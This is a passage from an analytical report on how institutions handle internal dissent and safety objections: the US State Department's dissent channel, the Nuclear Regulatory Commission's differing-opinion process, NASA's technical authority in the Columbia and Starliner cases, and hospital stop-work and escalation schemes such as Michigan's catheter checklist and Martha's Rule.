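The channel's origins fit this argument. In November 1970 more than 50 Foreign Service officers signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and somebody leaked it. The Foreign Service Journal recounts that Nixon rang a senior State Department official in the middle of the night and demanded that the department fire the signatories immediately. The department did not fire them, and about three months later it established the right to dissent. POGO says officials hoped the channel would reduce leaks and bring them better information. Under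 the State Department's 1998 rules, anyone who reveals a message to unauthorised people can face disciplinary action. This protects the dissenter but also denies them public support.

The Foreign Service Journal, published by the diplomats' professional association, gives a more favourable account. It reports that dissent messages have prompted policy reviews, brought other offices into a discussion and changed a policy's timetable. It also reports that some messages that failed at first influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. A new timetable is a changed decision, and a review may lead to one, but influence on later thinking is much harder to trace to a particular message.

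The public cases may make the channel look weaker than it is. The Congressional Research Service concluded from the few available messages that dissent messages may rarely affect foreign policy. Its examples include dissents against the Iraq war in 2003 and 2004, a 2016 message on Syria from 51 diplomats, and a 2017 protest against President Trump's travel ban that nearly 1,000 people reportedly endorsed. None appears to have changed policy, but all of them concerned presidential decisions, which a reply from the policy planning staff could not have reversed.

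POGO reports that John Kerry, then Secretary of State, met several of the people who wrote the Syria message, and press reports at the time suggested that he leaned towards their view. The administration still kept its policy.

Many other messages concern smaller matters. The Foreign Service Journal reports that in the 1990s the largest share of messages dealt with relations with individual countries and consular affairs. Senior officials can often change policy on these matters without asking the White House, and the press has less reason to print a leaked memo about visas.

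Even there, a message may have some influence without changing a decision. In 2017 Elzar Camper, a diplomatic security specialist, proposed giving the department's security bureau a bigger role in vetting visa applicants. According to POGO, the department's leaders expressed some appreciation but did not engage with Camper's main concerns. The security bureau was more supportive and used some of the recommendations as talking points in meetings with National Security Council officials.

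Gurman and the Journal could therefore both be right. A channel can keep arguments about a war out of the press and still improve a visa procedure. But it would improve few such procedures, because diplomats send only eight or nine messages a year. The record, according to The Foreign Service Journal, is 33 in 1977, and one officer sent quite a few of those. If one message in ten changed a decision, the channel would change about one decision a year.

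Diplomats were still turning to the channel in 2025. In March, Reuters reported that more than 700 people had signed a message protesting the dismantling of USAID and expected to file it as a dissent. The government closed the agency that summer anyway.

### How many nuclear objections succeed

It is hard to tell how often dissents at the NRC succeed, even from the agency's published figures. In 2014 the NRC reported that its staff had filed 28 differing professional opinions since 2004. Officials had ruled on 24, and one employee had withdrawn theirs.

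The agency surveyed the 12 people who had filed an opinion and still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said that management had heard their views. Eight considered the panel knowledgeable, independent, impartial and thorough, and seven said that the process had added value to the final decision. These are good results for such a contentious process, but respondents could have said it added value even if it only led to a better explanation of the same decision. The survey also excluded people who had left the agency, some of whom may have left because of the dispute.

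The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told Congress in a 2025 report that its employees had filed 63 differing professional opinions since 2008 and appealed 25 of them. Only one appeal changed the outcome, and the NRC concluded that appeals were not worth the resources they took.

One success in 25 appeals is a poor measure of the whole programme, because employees who win the first time have no reason to appeal. The 38 cases without an appeal could include people who won, lost and gave up, or withdrew. The report to Congress does not separate these groups or count the first decisions that changed something. If everyone who appealed had lost the first decision outright, the share of filings that changed the outcome could be anywhere from about 2% (1 in 63) to about 62% (39 in 63).

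Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, found that the agency had also never explicitly said what would make the two processes effective. Harrison called an objection "viable" if, under the right conditions, it would substantially change a decision, a position or the reasons for it. Such an objection does good only if the employee files it and the reviewers reach an appropriate decision.

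Harrison also found that interviewees broadly agreed the NRC would keep both processes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing and a response. A hearing may be worth having for its own sake, but an agency that takes this view has less reason to count how many decisions change, and the NRC's totals omit that figure.

### Two disputes about reactors

A dispute about the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California went through every stage of the NRC's system. The plant stands near several earthquake faults, and Michael Peck had been the NRC's senior inspector there. Peck concluded from a 2011 study by the plant's owner that three of the faults could shake the reactors harder than one of their licence limits allowed. He argued that the reactors should not run until the owner had shown that the safety equipment could withstand the shaking.

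Peck filed a non-concurrence over an inspection report in 2012, then a differing professional opinion in 2013. The NRC answered that engineers had already assessed the plant for a stronger earthquake on another fault, the Hosgri. The head of the NRC's reactor office ruled against Peck in May 2014, and Peck appealed. That September, shortly after the Associated Press made the dispute public, the executive director for operations rejected the appeal, and the reactors kept running.

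Peck lost but, unlike Cassidy, received a technical reason that other engineers could examine. The central question was whether the old Hosgri assessment was an adequate substitute for the test Peck wanted. Anyone who later found a flaw in that assessment would know which decision to reopen.

An earlier objection did lead to a change after about ten years. From the early 1990s, Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, argued that the agency was underestimating the danger from cracks in steam generator tubes, which separate a reactor's radioactive water from the water that becomes steam for the turbines. The NRC eventually asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of independent experts, to examine the dispute.

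The committee's report, *Voltage-Based Alternative Repair Criteria* (2001), broadly accepted the NRC's method of deciding which cracked tubes could stay in use. It also recommended further work on several of Hopenfeld's technical questions, and the NRC added that work to its plan for steam generators. Hopenfeld had changed what the agency studied, but power stations could keep using the disputed method in the meantime.

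### Faster rulings and no appeals

People have persistently complained that the NRC's system is slow. Harrison drew on two decades of reviews, including an audit by the agency's inspector general in 2000, and collected more than 400 concerns from staff, managers and outsiders. The agency's tracking data confirmed the delays. Harrison recommended that the agency appoint an ombudsman to help people find informal solutions, as NASA, the FDA and the drug company Pfizer had done, and that it publicise the results of more cases.

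The 2023 directive introduced quick settlement meetings and allowed deputies to issue decisions. Its target times for a decision and an appeal still totaled 212 business days, or about ten months. The NRC defended taking time over difficult cases and warned against a "schedule-driven process" that ignored how serious or complex an issue was. Senior officials were to act on any immediate danger without waiting for the panel.

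Congress then pushed the agency to work faster. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, it told the NRC to keep a dissent's effect on decisions and schedules proportionate to its importance for safety. In its 2025 report the NRC described a new process that has no appeals and would take no more than 30 days for a differing professional opinion and 20 for a non-concurrence. Employees must first try to settle the matter by talking to managers. Staff then use a screening tool to rate the issue's significance as low, medium or high. They record and close low-rated issues, review medium ones further, and transfer high ones to other processes, such as the one for urgent safety problems.

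The NRC has since set shorter targets of 11 to 21 business days for resolving a differing professional opinion and 11 to 15 for a non-concurrence, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff assigned to a case will work only on that case until they finish, and they will first check whether the agency has already answered the same objection. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 days, compared with the historical average of 59.

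Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that reviews would be just as thorough. He said that many past disputes had not been very significant for safety and that the agency did not want to spend years on such disputes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, had also recommended faster decisions and more ways to resolve disputes without escalation.

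Much of the reduction in time looks sensible, because a specialist who works on nothing else can finish in weeks what used to take months of spare hours, and the result need not be worse. Faster reviews also have a safety benefit, since a disputed position normally stays in force until the reviewers finish.

Speed matters more when the disputed position will be in force for a shorter time. If it will last 500 business days, about two years, and the danger is spread evenly over that time, a ruling after 135 days can avert at most 73% of the expected harm, while a ruling after 21 days can avert up to 96%. The quick reviews would then do more good as long as they upheld at least 76% as many valid objections as the slow ones. For a position that lasts ten years, the rulings could avert up to 95% and 99% of the harm, and the quick reviews would have to uphold about 95% as many valid objections.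 Thoroughness therefore matters most for long-lived rules, the kind of established position that differing professional opinions are meant to challenge.

The screening tool is a bigger risk than the timetable because it rates the probability of failure, which can be the very point in dispute. If an engineer puts that probability at 5%, a manager puts it at 0.1%, and the screeners side with the manager, they will record the objection and close it without anyone examining the engineer's calculation in depth.

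An appeal used to offer a way to correct such a mistake, because someone more senior than the official who had ruled on the dispute would review it. One reversal in 25 is a low rate, but it could still justify the programme if it prevented a serious accident. Officials may also write more careful decisions when they know their superiors could review them, and counting reversals does not measure this benefit. Employees can still take a safety concern to the inspector general or Congress, though that is a much bigger step than an appeal inside the agency.

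The new process began while the NRC was rewriting many of its rules. In September 2026 two senior members of Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, wrote to the NRC's chairman about changes covering 47 regulations and 27 rulemakings. In the letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about those changes, along with management's responses. With those documents, outsiders could compare each draft rule with its final version and count how many objections changed the text.

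## Engineers whose agreement is needed before work proceeds

An NRC manager can approve a document over an engineer's formal objection. In NASA's spaceflight projects, however, a specialist who does not answer to the project manager must agree before the project can depart from its safety requirements. If the two disagree, their superiors decide. NASA adopted this arrangement after it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Engineers had suspected damage to the shuttle's wing but could not get anyone to photograph it.

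### The requests for pictures of Columbia's wing

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Cameras on the ground recorded the strike but did not show what it had done. Bob Page, who chaired the group that studied launch footage, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center, for pictures of the wing in orbit. Hale knew how to request them from the military and agreed to look into it.

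The accident board's account, republished by Spaceflight Now, counts this as the first of three requests. It also lists at least eight other missed opportunities to find the damage. One came on the fourth day, when the NASA engineer Rodney Rocha emailed Johnson Space Center to ask whether anyone had told the crew to inspect the wing. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* says that nobody answered.

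The other two requests came a few days into the flight. A manager at the company that maintained the shuttles asked a shuttle programme office for pictures, and Rocha, who was by then helping to lead the team assessing the debris strike, asked the managers of the engineering department. The military had started looking into what it could do when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the effort stopped. She had looked for someone with a formal requirement for the pictures and found nobody, but she had not asked the debris team. Because Rocha's request had come through the engineering department rather than the mission's chain of command, managers assumed that the engineers wanted the pictures but the mission did not need them. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it to the managers.

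Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing everyone aboard.

The board found that the engineers wanted pictures to find out how badly the foam had damaged the wing, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures. The engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, although normally the programme had to show that it was safe. The board also blamed schedule pressure. NASA's leaders had set a date in February 2004 for launching a major section of the space station, and treating foam as a serious danger would have delayed the flights that had to come first.

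The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the information available during the flight was adequate to determine the foam's effect, according to findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now, so pictures might not have been essential. NASA's safety staff were also a weak check. The board reported in *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) that they had frequently accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, so a safety officer might well have signed off if NASA had required a signature in 2003.

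### Why the burden of proof matters

When there is little evidence, the outcome can depend entirely on who has to prove their case. Suppose, with invented figures, that NASA will accept a 1% chance that a part fails, and engineers have tested it 20 times. Even if it never failed, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 tests without a failure, while showing that it is above 1% would take at least two failures in the 20 tests. With one failure or none, neither side can prove its case, so the part flies if the engineers had to prove it dangerous but not if the programme had to prove it safe.

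The second rule is safer, but nobody can apply it strictly to a new spacecraft, which will never make 299 test flights. NASA therefore has to launch with some risks it cannot rule out and needs a way to decide who may accept them.

### A second chain of command

The accident board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. According to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a seminar for staff at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, NASA first planned a system of specially appointed "warrant holders", based on the US Navy's safety programme for submarines. The agency later adopted an arrangement closer to Goddard's existing one and applied it to all its projects.

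NASA now has three kinds of technical authority, covering engineering, safety, and health and medicine. The engineering authority on a Goddard project is usually its lead systems engineer. That person works on the project every day but holds the authority through a separate chain of command, which runs through the heads of engineering, the centre's director and NASA's chief engineer to the Administrator, who runs the agency. The project manager reports to the Administrator through a different chain. The engineering and safety chains are funded from outside the project, so a project manager can't cut the funding of an engineer who objects.

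According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, training material for an earlier version of the rules, the technical authority's direction on its own requirements binds the project manager, who can accept it or ask for a review higher up. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explain that a disagreement between them goes to the next level in each one's chain of command. The project manager therefore can't overrule the technical authority, but someone senior to both of them can.

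Anyone else who disagrees can use formal dissent, which NASA called a "dissenting opinion" until 2020. The dissenter has to believe that a decision is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher managers to review. They first notify the relevant technical authority, who warns the project manager and tries to settle the dispute. If that fails, the two sides agree on the details of the disagreement, and each sets out the risks as it sees them. They then identify the specific points in dispute for a decision. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal level by level, as far as the Administrator. Managers and technical authorities rule on these disputes, whereas the nuclear regulator would appoint a panel of specialists.

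Preparing the case this way also saves senior managers time. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* point out that even when the two sides can't agree, the next level up gets a clear account of the issue. Hyde and colleagues warn about "churn", in which people keep fighting a decision without filing a dissent, or delay work by threatening to file one. A formal dissent can end such a dispute because someone then has to rule on it.

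NASA's risk rules, in *NPR 8000.4C*, require a formal, transparent process for accepting any remaining risk. When people's safety is at stake, a technical authority must agree that the technical case is sound, the responsible manager must accept the risk, and the people who will bear it, or their representative, must consent. NASA records the decision with its assumptions and reasons so that engineers can find the decisions that relied on an assumption if it later turns out to be false.

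### How NASA decided to bring Starliner home empty

The most public test of this system began on 5 June 2024, when the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off for the International Space Station in Starliner, a capsule built by Boeing. It was the capsule's first crewed flight, and NASA planned for it to last eight to 14 days. Helium was leaking from the propulsion system, and as Starliner approached the station, five of its small manoeuvring thrusters failed, leaving it unable to move forward for a while. It docked after controllers recovered four of them.

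NASA's view changed over the next 11 weeks, according to SpaceNews. In mid-June Steve Stich, NASA's commercial crew programme manager, saw no scenario in which Starliner could not bring the astronauts home. In July engineers fired a thruster on the ground in the same pattern and reproduced the loss of thrust. A Teflon seal had swollen in the heat and restricted the flow of propellant. Stich said this increased discomfort because engineers could not predict how much use the thrusters would tolerate on the way back. Several might fail during the burn that takes the capsule out of orbit.

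Boeing drew the opposite conclusion from the tests. On 2 August it said publicly that the data supported flying the crew home in Starliner.

Reporters heard rumours that NASA staff had filed formal dissents. According to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024), officials replied that there was nothing to dissent from because NASA had not yet made a decision. Russ DeLoach, NASA's chief of safety, recalled that managers had asked people whether they had all the data they needed for a good decision, and that most wanted more work. This question was sensible because an engineer can answer "not yet" without proving that the Starliner capsule is dangerous.

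By late August NASA needed the docking port for the next crew, which was due to arrive in a SpaceX Dragon capsule. At a review on 24 August, all of NASA's representatives favoured sending Starliner back empty. Boeing said it would support a return with or without the crew. Bill Nelson, then NASA's Administrator, approved the decision. NASA took two other astronauts off the Dragon flight to free seats for Wilmore and Williams, who came home in March 2025, about nine months after launch.

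Starliner landed safely in September 2024 without its crew, Wilmore and Williams. One thruster on the crew capsule failed during the return, and investigators later found that losing its only remaining backup would have killed anyone aboard. The backup worked, so the two would probably have survived the trip. That doesn't make NASA's decision to keep them off it wrong, because the agency could not estimate the risk well beforehand and had another way to bring them home.

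### What the investigators found in 2026

In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts who advise NASA and Congress, praised how NASA had reached its decision. The panel had sat in on some of the meetings. It concluded that technical authorities had an appropriate voice and that NASA demanded proof of safety instead of making dissenters prove danger, the mistake it had made with Columbia.

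NASA's own investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to engineers, and their report, released in February 2026, was much less flattering. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), some interviewees felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. They described people in Boeing and the crew programme who presented the data so optimistically it seemed like lobbying. One said that taking the opposing side was like "pushing a rock uphill". Technical teams lacked time to evaluate the data. The mission management meetings had no published agenda, so people went to all of them in case NASA used one to decide how the crew would return.

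Several people remembered yelling, although Stich had told reporters in 2024 that the discussion was tense but not a "yelling screaming kind of meeting". Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) says witnesses also described colleagues berating safety engineers on muted microphones and a climate in which people ignored dissenting views. Staff from outside Boeing and the crew programme felt particularly excluded, according to Scientific American's *NASA says a litany of failures led to 2024 Boeing Starliner astronaut*.

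These accounts may describe different parts of the same summer. The panel saw formal meetings and talked to leaders, so its account is good evidence of how NASA made the final decision. The interviews are better evidence of what it was like to disagree in the weeks before. Formal dissent would not have helped much in those weeks, because Hyde and colleagues say it requires a decision that has already been made. An engineer whom colleagues shouted down in July had no decision to formally dissent from until late August.

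The investigators' most serious findings concern decisions before the launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier flights, which were uncrewed, in 2019 and 2022. Tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. NASA accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving the overheating, and the investigators concluded that it had in effect mischaracterised the severity of the risk. Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator after the flight, told reporters that the earlier investigations had often stopped before they reached the real cause. According to Aerospace America, he also said that some had got the immediate cause wrong.

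The advisory panel had noted a similar problem in its otherwise favourable report. NASA had waived a requirement for backup thrusters on the crew capsule, the kind of waiver that technical authorities exist to control. It apparently lacked the data to justify the waiver, and the panel could not tell how NASA had reached the decision.

In the five years before Starliner's crewed flight, the launch date kept slipping a little at a time, so the team spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. Central Florida Public Media's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026) reports that investigators counted more than 30 launch attempts and described the result as "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue".

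NASA's relationship with Boeing made the risk harder to judge. Boeing designed the capsule and sold NASA a transport service, and the investigators found that NASA's hands-off approach meant it knew too little about the spacecraft to accept it with confidence. They also blamed Boeing's systems engineering and the crew programme's wish to have two companies that could carry astronauts. NASA said in its announcement that it had let this wish influence engineering and operational decisions. SpaceX was already flying crews, so rejecting Starliner would have left NASA dependent on one supplier.

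### Comparing Columbia and Starliner

The reforms may not explain why NASA handled Columbia and Starliner differently. In 2003, managers stopped a request for pictures of Columbia, and seven people died. In 2024, NASA tested Starliner's thrusters for 11 weeks and kept two astronauts out of the capsule because it did not trust it.

But the later decision was easier in several ways. Starliner's thruster failures were obvious, while nobody could see the hole in Columbia's wing. Wilmore and Williams could wait safely on the space station, and NASA had a Dragon capsule available in 2024. Columbia's crew had limited supplies and no station to wait in. The accident board judged that another shuttle might have rescued them if NASA had found the damage early, but only with a rushed and dangerous launch. Starliner had also completed the parts of its test that needed people aboard. And NASA's managers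 remembered Columbia, which could have made them more careful even without new rules. Ken Bowersox, who announced the Starliner decision alongside Stich, had been on the space station when Columbia was lost.

Comparing Starliner before its launch with Starliner in orbit is more informative, because the programme, the thrusters and the system of technical authorities were the same. Before the launch, NASA accepted a thruster risk it did not understand, but it refused one once Starliner was in orbit. Engineers' agreement was required both times, so that requirement can't explain the difference. In orbit, engineers had fresh evidence of failure, and refusing was easier because the crew had another way home. Refusing before the launch would have further delayed a programme that was already years late.

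All of NASA's representatives agreed in the August vote, so it does not show whether a technical authority could have stopped the agency's leaders from using Starliner. A harder test would be a case in which the programme manager wanted to proceed, one engineer refused, and senior managers had to choose between them. The officials who explained the decision cited the thruster tests, and the public accounts do not identify any one objection that changed the plan.

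### Whether the signature becomes a formality

Critics argue that a required signature means little if the people who sign depend on leaders who want the launch. NASA's two chains of command both end with the Administrator, who also answers to Congress for missed dates. An engineer who refuses to sign may have to work with the same managers on the next project.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that three specialists must sign and each has a 50% chance of spotting an unacceptable risk. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If the second and third follow the first, it stays at 50%, however many signatures the form has. Adding independent specialists also blocks more sound plans. If each wrongly blocks 5% of them, three will block about 14%.

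NASA's rules have not always kept the signers separate. *Technical Authority Process*, another NASA training document, describes cases in which the project manager had to agree to the appointment of the engineering authority. It also allowed that authority to serve as the project's systems engineering manager, although it stated the principle that nobody can grade their own work. In 2018, fifteen years after the Columbia accident, NASA reviewed the arrangement and decided to keep independent funding, according to its *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). But the plan in its *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018) still included working out which posts needed that funding and where there were gaps.

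Starliner's launch also supports the critics' view. Isaacman said witnesses often described a belief that the crew programme's management could succeed only if Starliner launched. If a technical authority objected to accepting the thruster risk, the objection did not stop the launch.

However, the panel considered open retaliation for raising a safety concern "exceedingly unlikely" at NASA and had seen no evidence of it. It did worry about subtler discouragement, such as dismissive or disdainful replies, and the investigators' interviews suggest that this worry was justified. NASA's representatives also went against Boeing's stated position in August 2024, although doing so considerably set back a programme that NASA wanted to succeed. People who sign whatever their leaders want would have been little use in those 11 weeks, but most of the people DeLoach described had asked for more work.

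The signature is therefore more than a formality in at least some cases, though the evidence doesn't show how many. A useful study would record how often technical authorities refuse to sign, what happens next, and what changes projects make to get a signature. A low refusal rate alone would be ambiguous, since project managers may fix a design early because they expect a refusal.

A specialist who is independent of the project manager still needs the data. Under the Starliner contract, Boeing knew the thrusters better than NASA's engineers did. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* summarises the advisory panel's next report, in which the panel found that the contract had made it harder for NASA to assert its responsibility for the crew's safety. It recommended that future contracts give NASA enough technical information and oversight to match that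 responsibility. Isaacman has promised closer oversight of contractors and is moving some of their jobs into NASA to rebuild its engineering skills.

The panel also recommended that NASA's rules require a prompt mishap declaration after any event that threatens a crew or spacecraft, rather than leave the decision to managers. NASA did not declare a mishap when Starliner lost control near the station, although the costs came to more than 100 times the $2 million threshold for the most serious category. Isaacman attributed this to concern for the programme's reputation. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said that an early declaration would have made it much clearer who should decide how the crew came home. NASA declared the mishap in February 2026, 20 months after the thrusters failed. In June, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite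 unclear timeline* (2026), NASA was still working with Boeing on the investigators' findings, and Starliner's next flight, without a crew, could be as much as a year away.

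## Staff and patients who can stop work or call in another team

Some hospitals give staff the authority to stop work immediately, then judge the concern later, because some concerns leave no time for a panel to rule. A nurse who sees a doctor with unwashed hands about to put a tube into a patient's vein has a few seconds to object, whereas NASA's engineers spent 11 weeks studying Starliner's thrusters while its crew waited on the space station. Other hospitals let a worried nurse, patient or relative call in a second team while the first keeps working.

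### Who can halt what

A hospital that lets staff or patients stop work or call in another team has to decide who can do so, what work stops, who must come and how quickly, and how normal work resumes. Leaving one of these undecided can make the rest useless. For example, a nurse who is allowed to stop an operation but has no one to call to settle the dispute has to deal with an angry surgeon alone.

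The table compares four arrangements: the checklist that Michigan's intensive care units adopted for inserting catheters, the safety alerts at Seattle's Virginia Mason hospital, the rapid response teams that many hospitals now have, and Martha's Rule, which England's National Health Service (NHS) introduced in 2024.

| | Catheter checklist | Virginia Mason alert | Rapid response team | Martha's Rule |
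|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | A colleague watching the insertion | Any employee | Mostly ward staff | Patients, families and staff |
| What halts | The insertion, except in an emergency | The unsafe process, in serious cases | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who must respond | The person inserting the catheter | The manager responsible | Staff trained in intensive care | A different clinical team |
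| How fast | Immediately | Immediately, in serious cases | Within minutes | Urgently |
| How it ends | They correct the missed step | Managers make the process safe | The team treats or moves the patient, or leaves advice | The team changes the care, moves the patient or leaves advice |

Calling in a second team disrupts care less than stopping work, because the patient's treatment continues. But it protects the patient less when the treatment itself is the danger, since a wrong drug keeps flowing until someone arrives and turns it off.

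### The catheter checklist in Michigan

Intensive care staff often give very ill patients drugs and fluids through a central venous catheter, a tube that ends at or near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube and cause an infection. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate that these infections were causing up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive care units.

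Their project asked staff to follow five existing recommendations: wash their hands, cover the patient and themselves with sterile barriers, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the groin if possible, and remove catheters the patient no longer needs. A checklist recorded whether they did. If someone skipped a step when it was not an emergency, a colleague stopped them.

The paper doesn't specify who stopped the work. *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues, 2004) describes an earlier project at Johns Hopkins Hospital in which nurses did. This reverses the usual order of authority on a ward, but only over steps the hospital has already agreed on, so a nurse doesn't need to know more medicine than the doctor to see that a step on the list hasn't been checked off.

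The Michigan analysis covered 103 intensive care units in 67 hospitals. Before the project, the units had an average of 7.7 infections per 1,000 days patients spent with a catheter, and the median unit had 2.7. Within three months of starting, the median was zero, so at least half of the units had no infections in that quarter. By 16 to 18 months, the average was 1.4. After adjusting for hospital size and type, Pronovost and colleagues estimated that infections had fallen by 66%.

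Nobody can tell how much of this came from the power to stop an insertion, because every unit received it as part of a package. Staff also had training, a cart holding all the supplies, daily discussions about removing catheters, and regular reports of their own infection rates. At about the same time, the units introduced a daily goals sheet, a programme to prevent pneumonia in patients on ventilators, and another to improve the safety culture. According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, each team included a doctor, a nurse and a senior manager, such as a hospital executive. A nurse who stopped a doctor may therefore have had unusually good support from senior management.

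Some of the package could have worked without anyone challenging a colleague. When the project began, 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 56 did.

Counting the stopped insertions would not show the effect of letting nurses stop them either, since a doctor who expects a nurse to intervene may wash their hands without being told. A better test would give every unit the checklist, the cart and the training, but let nurses stop insertions in only a randomly chosen half of the units.

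The Michigan study also had no control group, because all the teams wanted to take part and to choose when they started. Only 55 of the 103 units supplied infection figures from before the project. Infections fell even more in the 53 units that reported continuously from the beginning, so the missing figures probably don't explain the result.

Later studies suggest that the package as a whole worked, at least in some places. *Explaining Matching Michigan*, an ethnographic study of England's attempt to repeat the project, describes two of them. One compared 95 of the Michigan project's hospitals with 364 others in the surrounding region. It found that deaths in hospital had decreased in the Michigan group, but deaths within 30 days had not fallen significantly faster than in the other hospitals. The other study randomly assigned hospitals elsewhere to the programme, and their infection rates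 fell by more than the general trend.

The evidence from the English attempt was weaker. Bion and colleagues reported in *'Matching Michigan'* (2013) that infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days, but the decline did not speed up after staff were trained. They concluded that it was probably part of a wider fall in hospital infections. England's starting rate was about half of Michigan's average, so a checklist had fewer infections to prevent.

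### Alerts at Virginia Mason

A catheter checklist covers one task with five known steps. Virginia Mason tried to extend stop authority to anything that might harm a patient. It borrowed the idea from Toyota, where assembly workers pull a cord when they see a fault. Since 2002, any employee has been able to issue a patient safety alert. The responsible manager must respond, and in the most serious cases senior leaders stop their other work and the process stays halted until they have made it safe.

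Furman and Caplan, who wrote the main account, *Applying the Toyota Production System* (2007), both helped to run Virginia Mason's safety work. The hospital's figures on alerts and response times come from its own records, without a comparison hospital. Even an accurate count would be ambiguous, because alerts can increase when care becomes more dangerous or when staff become more willing to report, but the hospital treats an increase as a good sign.

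The system depends on somebody noticing the danger. In 2004, two years after the alerts began, staff at Virginia Mason injected a patient named Mary McClinton with antiseptic instead of the dye they needed for an X-ray procedure, and she died. Both were clear liquids in unlabelled containers. Everyone in the room had the authority to stop the injection, but nobody knew the liquid was antiseptic.

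### Rapid response teams and the calls nobody makes

Patients whose hearts stop on an ordinary ward have often shown warning signs for hours, such as a racing pulse or low blood pressure. A rapid response team brings intensive care staff to the bedside before the heart stops. The hospital gives ward staff a list of criteria for calling the team, which usually includes serious worry about a patient, so a nurse can call without waiting for the patient's own doctor to agree.

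The largest early test was MERIT, an Australian trial published by Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2005) as *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*. They randomly assigned 12 of 23 hospitals to introduce a team, while the other 11 continued as before. They then counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care.

The hospitals with the new teams had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But they had only slightly fewer of the serious events, at 5.3 per 1,000 admissions compared with 5.9, a gap that could easily have arisen by chance.

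One reason may be that staff often did not call the team. In the hospitals with teams, staff had called for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. Suppose, for illustration, that a team could prevent half of serious events if staff called it in time. If they did so for only 30% of those events, the team would prevent 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of them, and a trial of 23 hospitals could easily miss an effect that small. MERIT is therefore better evidence about the effect of introducing a team than about what a team can do when staff call it.

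It also shows that a formal right to call may achieve little by itself. These staff had written criteria, permission to call, and a team ready to come. A nurse may still have failed to notice that a patient's blood pressure met the threshold, thought the ward doctor had things under control, or feared looking foolish. Training people to speak up addresses only that fear, and with mixed results.

Later reviews were more favourable. *Rapid Response Teams* (Chan, Jain and colleagues, 2010) combined 18 studies and found about a third fewer cardiac arrests outside intensive care among adults, but no clear reduction in hospital deaths. This may be partly because a team that advises against resuscitating a dying patient can lower the number of recorded arrests without preventing a death. *Rapid response systems* (Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon, 2015) included 29 studies and found that adult deaths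 were 13% lower. Most of this research compared hospitals before and after they introduced a team, so other improvements could have contributed.

### Martha's Rule

A patient's family can notice a change that staff miss, but may have no one else to appeal to if the doctor disagrees. Martha Mills, aged 13, injured her pancreas in a fall from a bike in 2021 and developed sepsis in hospital. Staff did not respond to her family's concerns that she was getting worse, and she died. A coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026).

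Under Martha's Rule, hospitals ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Staff who think colleagues are not responding to a deteriorating patient can ask a different team for a review at any time. Patients, families and carers can ask too, usually by phoning a number the hospital advertises. The law firm Hill Dickinson says in *The implementation of Martha's Rule* (2026) that the standard NHS contract for 2026/27 now requires hospitals to provide these services.

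People made more than 19,000 Martha’s Rule calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down the 13,481 calls made up to March 2026.

| Caller | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
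| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

When staff called to report that a patient was deteriorating, they were twice as likely as families to be right. But families identified more than twice as many deteriorating patients because they called five times as often. Restricting the phone line to staff would raise the share of calls that are correct, but would lose about three quarters of the useful calls about deterioration.

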